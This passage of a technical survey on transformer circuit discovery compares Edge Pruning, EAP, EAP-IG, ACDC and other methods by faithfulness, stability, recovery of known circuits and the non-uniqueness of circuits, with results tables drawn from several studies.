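| Edge Pruning | 0.25 / 2,756 s | 0.22 / 2,931 s | 0.20 / 3,042 s |

Only Edge Pruning did better than choosing at random between the two names, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. Its running time hardly grows with the dataset because the number of training steps is fixed. The comparison favours Edge Pruning somewhat, since its training minimises the same KL divergence shown in the table, but its circuits also had the best task performance on all four tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't include EAP-IG, which would have been a stronger competitor than EAP.

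ACDC and EAP came much closer on an IOI dataset with only one template. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time, or estimating their effects from gradients, works well enough when the task is that simple.

Edge Pruning also works on much larger models, but it needs a lot of memory. Each node has its own mix of clean and corrupted inputs, so the program must store every earlier output separately instead of keeping one running total. For CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 GPUs. Their circuit for evaluating logical expressions such as "(not False) and True" had 1,041 edges and an accuracy of 79%, compared with 82% for the full model. When they gave the model worked examples in the prompt, the circuit had 1,464 edges and an accuracy of 87%, compared with 89% for the full model.

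### Faithful circuits with missing edges

Edge Pruning treats OR gates much as ACDC does. One of the two edges is enough to reproduce the model's output, and the sparsity penalty removes the other. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out a backup that the model has.

Chen and colleagues test for this by removing the circuit from the model and measuring how well the rest can still do the task. If the circuit is complete, accuracy should collapse. These are their results for 500-edge circuits on IOI:

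| Method | Edges found in an OR gate | Accuracy left, noising only | Accuracy left, noising and denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | none | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ACDC | one | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Edge Pruning | one | 0.55 | 0.43 |

In their toy model, all three methods find every AND and ADDER edge, so they differ only on OR gates. Adding denoising helped EAP most, as expected for the method that finds no OR edges without it. It barely helped ACDC at this size, although the gap was wider for ACDC circuits of 1,000 edges or more.

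If either edge of an OR gate is sufficient, repeated runs should select different edges. Chen and colleagues compared circuits from 30 random seeds and found that adding denoising reduced the differences between them. For 500-edge IOI circuits, the average number of edges that differed between two runs fell by about 45 for Edge Pruning, 15 for ACDC and 2 for EAP. Bhaskar and colleagues report that the sparsity and faithfulness of their circuits hardly vary with the starting values. The two findings are compatible because different edges can give equally faithful circuits.

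The three gates don't cover every joint effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing noising and denoising circuits can't identify an exclusive-or gate. In Hadad and colleagues' toy network, a needlessly large circuit passed the single-removal test because of such a gate.

### Attribution scores as a first filter

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP before Edge Pruning. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They used EAP with a very low threshold to discard the weakest edges, set the starting masks of the remaining edges from their EAP scores, and then trained the masks as usual.

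They describe the method as 46% faster than "baseline algorithms", but that figure is relative to Edge Pruning alone. EAP is far faster than both:

| Method | Running time | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 s | 3.13 | – |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 s | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 1,579 s | 3.42 | 0.188 |

These results are for IOI on GPT-2 small, the only task and model Gu and colleagues tested, with about 94% of the edges removed (leaving roughly 2,000). The combined circuit is about as faithful as the one from Edge Pruning. Gu and colleagues don't separate the effect of the filter from that of the starting values, so either could account for the time saved.

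The low threshold is important because Gu and colleagues found that EAP alone, when it has to produce a small circuit, loses some of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. The loose filter kept four of these heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer, then head), and Edge Pruning then kept them too. Gu and colleagues did not tune the threshold, so it is unclear how much stricter the filter could be before it removed those heads.

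### Attribution scores as a starting point

A safer way to use the scores is to set the starting masks without discarding any edges. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this with EAP-IG scores in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, an entry in the shared task based on MIB. They rank the edges within each layer by absolute score and convert the ranks into probabilities of keeping each edge. They choose the conversion so that the average probability matches a starting sparsity, such as 90%. They then calculate the $\log\alpha$ that gives each probability and train for 1,000 steps.

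An edge with a low score therefore starts with a low chance of being in the circuit, but training can raise that chance. This may be slow. A small change in $\log\alpha$ doesn't affect the output when the mask is exactly 0, so training provides little information about whether an edge would help if its mask is nearly always 0.

MIB needs circuits of ten sizes, so Mondorf and colleagues don't simply round the masks. They use the trained masks as new edge scores. Masks have no sign, so they take it either from the original EAP-IG score or from the gradient of the metric with respect to the mask. They also tried averaging these scores with those of three EAP variants. Each cell gives CPR (higher is better) and then CMD (lower is better) on MIB's private test set:

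| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Average with three EAP variants | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

Training the masks raised CPR a lot for GPT-2 small and hardly changed it for Qwen-2.5, while CMD got slightly worse in all three cases. CMD probably got worse because the masks are trained for one sparsity level, usually 97.5%, whereas CMD depends mostly on much larger circuits, and training provides little information for ranking the edges that only those circuits include. Mondorf and colleagues report no results for Edge Pruning with ordinary starting values, so the table doesn't show how much the EAP-IG scores helped.

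### Edges that a filter removes for good

Using the scores as a filter is riskier than using them as a starting point because the second stage can't recover a discarded edge. If both edges of an OR gate score zero, the filter removes both, and ACDC or Edge Pruning then works on a graph that lacks them. Removing them can also leave the edges into the gate's two heads with no path to the output.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, measured this loss for a filter that keeps the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small with the highest EAP-IG scores. The circuit with all 3,000 edges, from which a second stage would select, had a faithfulness above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.85 on some versions of the task of completing Python documentation. Faithfulness here is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the KL divergence with every edge corrupted. Khadka left out induction, the task of continuing a sequence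 that appeared earlier in the text, because a faithful circuit needed a candidate set of about 16,000 edges, or half the graph.

Measuring the filtered graph's faithfulness before the second stage, as Khadka did, would reveal an OR gate that had lost both its edges, but not one that had lost only one, because the output would be unchanged.

MechRL's second stage is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. After each removal, the program runs the model, rewards the policy for making the circuit smaller, and penalizes it heavily if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka trained a single policy on twelve tasks and applied it to seven new ones, in most cases to test whether a pruning strategy learned on some tasks would work on others.

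Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept scored too low for a top-n circuit of the same size. Deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks Khadka checked. The policy's circuits were at least as faithful as top-n circuits of equal size on nine of the ten tasks.

But ACDC usually found smaller circuits. The table gives the number of edges needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9:

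| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy selection | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | more than 3,000 | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |

In the syllogism tasks, the model outputs whether a statement is true, given that it matches or is the opposite of another. Greedy selection from EAP-IG scores does almost as well as ACDC on greater-than, but needs more than ten times as many edges on the syllogisms. Unlike this method, ACDC both uses exact measurements and tests edges in the remaining circuit, so some of the difference may come from the exact measurements rather than the testing.

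ACDC does much better in Khadka's tests than in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison, where about 1,100 edges weren't enough on IOI. Khadka's IOI tasks each use a single sentence frame and 20 pairs of sentences, which is consistent with ACDC working well when the examples are alike. ACDC failed on naming a country's capital, where its best faithfulness was 0.72.

MechRL compares less favourably than the table might suggest once its training compute is counted. The policy takes about 2,500 forward passes to find a circuit, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC, but training it took about 600,000. For the syllogisms, Khadka trained it further on each task, which took another 40,000.

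### Choosing a circuit for a single prompt

Scores are least reliable when they come from a single prompt, because there are no other examples to average out the noise. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) found that 1,000-edge circuits for individual IOI prompts recovered less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on average, while a circuit of the same size for the whole dataset recovered about 65%.

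To solve this, they build several circuits and test them. For each prompt, they write nine paraphrases and compute EAP-IG scores separately for the original and each paraphrase. Greedy selection then gives ten candidate circuits of the same size. They run all ten on the original prompt and keep the most faithful one.

They also change the measure of faithfulness. For a single prompt, the gap between the model's performance on the clean and corrupted versions can be tiny, and dividing by it gives extreme values. In one of their examples, a circuit has an ordinary faithfulness of 2.15. They instead use normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

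$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{M(\text{model}) - M(\text{circuit})}{M(\text{model}) - M(\varnothing)}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

NDF is 1 when the circuit performs exactly as well as the model, and it can't fall below zero. Like CMD, it penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse. The circuit with a faithfulness of 2.15 has an NDF of zero.

Wu and Barez tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, using multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. Circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total) reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits built from the original prompt's scores alone needed about 200,000 edges (51.7%) to do as well. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases did not help, so the gain seems to come from testing the candidates.

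Part of this gain could be luck, because the method chooses and evaluates the winner on the same prompt. If each candidate had an independent 10% chance of matching the model by accident, at least one of ten would do so 65% of the time. Wu and Barez examined this on one IOI prompt with 500-edge circuits. The circuits from the prompt, its paraphrases and the whole dataset all had 66 edges in common. That is far more than chance would produce, but it leaves most of each circuit unexplained.

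They also tested whether a higher NDF makes a circuit more useful. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small strongly favoured the stereotypical pronoun, they removed gender-related features found in the best and worst of the ten circuits. The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was initially 0.54. Removing features found in the best circuits reduced it by 0.063 on average, compared with 0.011 for the worst. The difference is statistically clear, although neither change removes much of the bias.

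Testing more candidates helps less and less, since further paraphrases tend to give similar circuits. An edge that scores poorly on the prompt and on every paraphrase won't be in any candidate circuit unless the greedy search includes it to connect other edges.

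## How much the circuit depends on the rule, the data and the settings

Most evidence for a selection rule comes from the people who proposed it, and different groups use different tasks, sizes and measures. Arad and colleagues organised the closest thing to a common test, a shared task that tested every entry on data hidden from the teams. For IOI, the hidden data contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

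### The shared task's private test

Three teams entered. Nikankin and colleagues tried to improve selection with the integer program, the minimum share of positive edges (PNR) and the bootstrap filter. Mondorf and colleagues combined several scoring methods, and Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths (IPE). All three teams have results for three pairs of model and task. Each cell gives CPR (higher is better) and then CMD (lower is better):

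| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, official tables | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, private test | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Integer program, PNR and filter | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Average of three EAP variants | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
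| Average of all four | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

EAP-IG has two rows because its reported values differ between sources. The row in the official tables exactly matches the public-test results of Mueller and colleagues, but Mondorf and colleagues report different values on the private test. The official tables therefore seem to compare private-test entries with a public-test baseline.

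The verdict on better edge selection depends on which row the entry is compared with. It has a lower CMD than the official row on both IOI pairs, and Arad and colleagues call its CMD scores especially strong. Compared with the private-test row, its CMD is tied on both IOI pairs and worse on MCQA, and its CPR is no higher in any of these three cases.

Nikankin and colleagues also have results for six other pairs, for which only the official baseline is available:

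| Model and task | EAP-IG, official tables | Integer program, PNR and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, IOI | 3.20 / 0.04 | 3.01 / 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1, IOI | 2.08 / 0.01 | 2.39 / 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1, arithmetic | 0.99 / 0.00 | 1.04 / 0.01 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 1.64 / 0.06 | 1.70 / 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1, MCQA | 1.05 / 0.14 | 1.22 / 0.45 |
| Gemma-2, ARC (easy) | 1.53 / 0.04 | 1.63 / 0.03 |

EAP-IG's CPR differs by up to 0.10 between the two test sets, and only the CPR gains on IOI and MCQA with Llama-3.1 are clearly larger than that. The MCQA gain comes with three times the CMD.

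MCQA results are also noisy because each test set has only 50 questions. The average of three EAP variants has a CPR of 0.99 on the public questions and 0.79 on the private ones, while the CPR of Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG rises from 0.99 to 1.16. A difference of 0.1 between two methods on this task is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Gains from scores and gains from selection

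Averaging the three EAP variants changes the scores but, as far as the descriptions show, not the selection rule, so its effect on CPR comes from scoring. Compared with the private baseline, averaging raised CPR by 0.22 and 0.15 on the two IOI pairs and lowered it by 0.36 on MCQA. The entry for better selection changed CPR by 0, −0.02 and −0.11 on the same three pairs. All the clear gains in CPR on these pairs therefore came from the entries that changed the scores. No entry improved CMD by more than 0.01.

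Scoring and selection are harder to separate in the other methods. Edge Pruning selects edges jointly, but Mondorf and colleagues use its masks as scores for a further round of selection. The bootstrap filter selects edges and also changes the scores of those it keeps. The official tables have one row for all three of Nikankin and colleagues' techniques. They don't apply the integer program to Llama-3.1 in their paper, so the Llama results may come from the other two.

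To separate the effects of scoring and selection, someone would have to test every list of scores with every selection rule. In their validation results, Nikankin and colleagues compare several rules, but only on EAP-IG scores. Arad and colleagues found no method that was clearly best overall, and they did not compare how much compute the methods need.

### Recovering circuits that are known in advance

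CPR and CMD measure behaviour, so they can't show whether a method found the right edges. Tan, Maynard and colleagues checked the edges directly, using 16 small transformers with known circuits. Each model starts as a short program for processing sequences. A compiler turns the program into a transformer, which determines the circuit. A second transformer, whose weights look more like those of an ordinary model, then learns to do the same computation through the same circuit. The models' graphs have between 110 and 1,520 edges, and the median circuit contains 5.7% of its graph's edges.

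Their main measure is edge AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random edge in the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but a selection rule uses only the highest-scoring edges.

Suppose a graph has 262 edges (the median here), and 15 of them form the circuit. If 15 wrong edges rank first, followed by the 15 right ones, each right edge still outranks 232 of the 247 wrong ones. The AUROC is then 232/247, or 0.94, even though none of the top 15 edges are in the circuit. In a graph the size of GPT-2 small's, 1,000 wrong edges could rank ahead of a 300-edge circuit and the AUROC would still be 0.97.

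Average precision is more sensitive to the top of the ranking. It goes down the list and, at each right edge, records the share of edges so far that are right, then averages those shares. In the 262-edge example it is only 0.32. Precision and recall judge a selected set directly: precision is the share of selected edges that are right, and recall is the share of right edges that the method selected. For circuits no larger than the true one, the results were:

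| Method | AUROC | Average precision | Precision | Recall | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| Graph network | 0.945 | 0.489 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |

AUROC, precision and recall are medians over the 16 models, and the other two columns are means. The graph network is the researchers' own method. It learns from 25 other models with known circuits what a circuit edge looks like. (Its AUROC here comes from a different version of the network than its other results.)

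Every method misses more than 40% of the true edges when its circuit is the same size as the true one, even if its AUROC is above 0.95. The learned mask matches the model's behaviour far better than EAP does, as measured by CMD, but finds fewer of the true edges. Hanna and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-2 small, where an EAP circuit included at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made greater-than circuit but was only 51% faithful.

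Even the ranking of methods depends on which cut-offs are used. The table's AUROC uses every possible cut-off, but when Tan, Maynard and colleagues used only MIB's ten circuit sizes, the graph network's median moved slightly ahead of ACDC's and EAP's. They used validation data to choose between top-n and greedy selection separately for each scoring method, so the study doesn't compare the two rules.

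### Other samples and other settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They resampled the data 100 times and repeated the whole discovery process each time. They also changed the wording of the prompts, the corruption, the scoring method and how they averaged scores. Their tests cover IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B.

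The comparisons use the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 300-edge circuits with 200 edges in common have an index of 200/400, or 0.5. Two random circuits of that size in GPT-2 small would score below 0.01.

Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were unstable under nearly every kind of change. Part of the cause is that an edge's exact effect varies widely from one pair of sentences to the next, so its average depends on which pairs are in the sample. EAP and EAP-IG add estimation errors, and selection can then turn a small change in the scores into a large change in the circuit.

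In the eight-edge graph from the earlier sections, changing one score can replace every edge in the circuit. With a budget of three edges, the integer program selects the route through A and B, whose total score of 12 beats the 11 of the route through C. If a new sample lowers the score of A→B from 5 to 3.5, the first total falls to 10.5 and the program switches to the route through C. Top-n selection would keep the same three edges as before, but they don't form a circuit with either sample.

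Resampling doesn't always matter this much. Haklay and colleagues found that the top 1% of GPT-2 small's edges for IOI differed by only 3.9% between samples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) draws four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 and finds that another scoring method, CEAP, gives circuits that are about as faithful as EAP-IG's and at least as stable. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scores and would affect any selection rule. The paper also reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and it runs discovery separately for each template. A dataset that mixes templates may produce a circuit that describes none of them well.

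### Keeping the edges that survive every setting

If the circuit changes with the threshold, a researcher can try many thresholds and see which edges stay. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs. The method computes one graph for a prompt, prunes it by influence under $B$ different settings, and gives each edge the share of settings that keep it:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\left[e \in E^{(b)}\right]$$

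Here $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges left under setting $b$, and the term in the sum is 1 if that set contains $e$ and 0 otherwise. The edges with a share of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh reports edges with a share of at least 0.5 as possible alternatives and rejects the rest as noise.

If each setting is stricter than the one before, the consensus (the edges that survive every setting) is the same as the strictest circuit. This happened on all 50 prompts when Parekh used three such settings with Gemma-2 2B. To avoid this, some settings have to be stricter on nodes and others stricter on edges. For example, one may keep few nodes but most of their edges (thresholds of 60% and 99%), while another keeps many nodes but a smaller share of their edges (90% and 95%). With nine settings of this kind, pairs of pruned graphs had an average Jaccard index of 0.33, and the consensus matched one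 of the nine on only 8 prompts.

The consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that survive at least one setting. With nine settings, they still contained 81% of the total absolute edge weight on Gemma-2 and 89% on Llama-3.2 1B. They retained more than an equal number of edges chosen by influence from that larger set on 47 of 50 Gemma-2 prompts, but beat a random choice from it on only 37. This is odd because, in another test, edges that survived all 25 settings had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one.

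A test on the model itself gives better support. Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with their values from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4 for the consensus nodes. It was 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, 1.6 for nodes of similar influence, and 34.2 for all the nodes that survived at least one setting.

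The share $s(e)$ comes with no statistical guarantee, even though it looks like a probability. *CIRCUS* borrows from stability selection, which resamples the data and can limit the number of false discoveries. That guarantee doesn't apply to *CIRCUS*, as Parekh says, because it uses a fixed list of settings that the researcher picks. Suppose six of nine settings keep an edge, for a share of 0.67. Adding nine looser settings that all keep it raises the share to 0.83 without any change to the model. All the settings also start from the same attribution graph, so an error in that graph can survive under every setting.

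The best single setting for each prompt also outperformed the consensus on 44 of 50 prompts for Gemma-2 and 14 of 20 for Llama-3.2. A researcher can't know in advance which setting will be best, but could test the candidates on the prompt, as Wu and Barez do with their ten circuits.

### Overlap that came from breaking ties

A setting can affect the result without anyone noticing. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They then asked whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights held at zero use the same circuit.

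Sheng and Fu ranked each model's attention heads by the number of connections each head has in the circuit, and compared the two models' top tens. Many heads had the same count, so the overlap depended heavily on how the program broke ties. On prompts that both models got right, the Jaccard index was 0.67 when the program broke ties by the heads' order in the model, which favours the same heads in both. The index fell to 0.03 when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, so the 0.67 is not good evidence for a shared mechanism.

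A comparison of groups of connections gave an index of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from random sampling weighted by the scores. Even a high index can mean little without a random baseline. Extracting the circuit twice from one model gave an index of about 0.8, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77 in the model with 75% of its weights at zero.

The low overlap isn't evidence that either circuit is wrong, because the two models were trained separately and may work differently. When the researchers ranked models with different training histories by the relative size of their circuits, the results were more stable, and the order stayed the same across repeated runs and different ways of representing attention. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state the type of graph, the selection rule and threshold, the rule for ties, the random baseline and the level at which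 they compare circuits.

### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

Instability would be a smaller problem if one circuit were right and the others were poor estimates of it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that a model can have many circuits for the same task, all equally good. They search for such circuits directly. Their method learns a mask over the edges of GPT-2 small, much as Edge Pruning does, but sets everything outside the circuit to zero instead of its corrupted value. After finding one circuit $R$, they train a new mask with an added penalty for using the same edges:

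$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

$E$ is the set of all edges, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability that the new mask keeps edge $e$. Two of the circuits they found for IOI were:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. As they collected 20 circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit of only three edges, and for each of those edges they could find good circuits that leave it out.

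They suggest this is expected because a large model contains so many possible subgraphs. GPT-2 small has more than $10^{1900}$ subgraphs of 1,000 edges, and more than one of them may pass a test of accuracy on a single task.

The result is strong evidence that a search can't be assumed to find a unique circuit, but weaker evidence that the intact model uses all these circuits. An answer counts as correct here if the right name is more likely than the wrong one. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 and one with a difference of 10 would therefore both score 100%, although the model's own average is about 3.8. Equally accurate circuits can thus differ in faithfulness as measured by CMD.

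The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. Removing A leaves all but 96 of B's edges in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to B, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The three-edge circuit must solve the task differently from the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. In their circuit, the answer depends on three kinds of heads working in sequence, and a chain from the input through all three to the output needs four edges.

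### Why faithfulness may not pick out one circuit

The problem also appears in models small enough to check completely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trains a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, then tests its possible circuits. Many of these circuits compute the function perfectly, and each of those has several valid interpretations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reduces the problem to a single OR gate, the kind of gate for which ACDC and Edge Pruning find only one of the two edges. Nodes A and B both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, A alone gives the right output for every input, and so does B alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because these two are the same size. Forcing one node to a chosen value does separate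 them:

| Test | Full model | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 1$, A forced to 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 1$, B forced to 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |

More than one circuit gives the right output, but only the circuit with both nodes matches the model in every row. The researcher can therefore identify a unique circuit only by also requiring it to respond to interventions as the model does.

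### What a non-unique circuit is good for

Chen, Jin and colleagues think each circuit is causally relevant and shows one way the model can do the task. They don't conclude that circuit discovery is pointless, but they think researchers should stop calling a circuit "the" mechanism. Several different sets of edges can each be enough for the task.

Different circuits may also amount to the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds separate circuits for different bands of inputs to one task, in five models. EAP-IG circuits large enough to reach half of the model's accuracy did only 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points better on their own band than on the others. If the circuits are interchangeable, a researcher can learn something about all of them by studying one. Size still matters, because EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the ACDC circuits kept only 2–15% of the accuracy of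 the four larger models, while the ACDC circuits kept 79–99%.

A circuit can support a useful prediction even if its exact edges are uncertain. Sheng and Fu removed the nodes that appeared in the circuit for a two-step proof but not in the circuits for its single steps. In one model, accuracy on the two-step proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single steps stayed above 99%.

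Circuits produced by different analysis choices have to be tested before they are treated as interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible analysis choices in combination and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. It focuses on explanations used in regulatory statements, where the choice of circuit can change what the statement claims.

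Which nodes a circuit needs to include also depends on how it will be used. In the two-node example, A alone is enough to predict the model's output perfectly, but for someone who wants to remove the behaviour, deleting A changes nothing, because B still carries the input.
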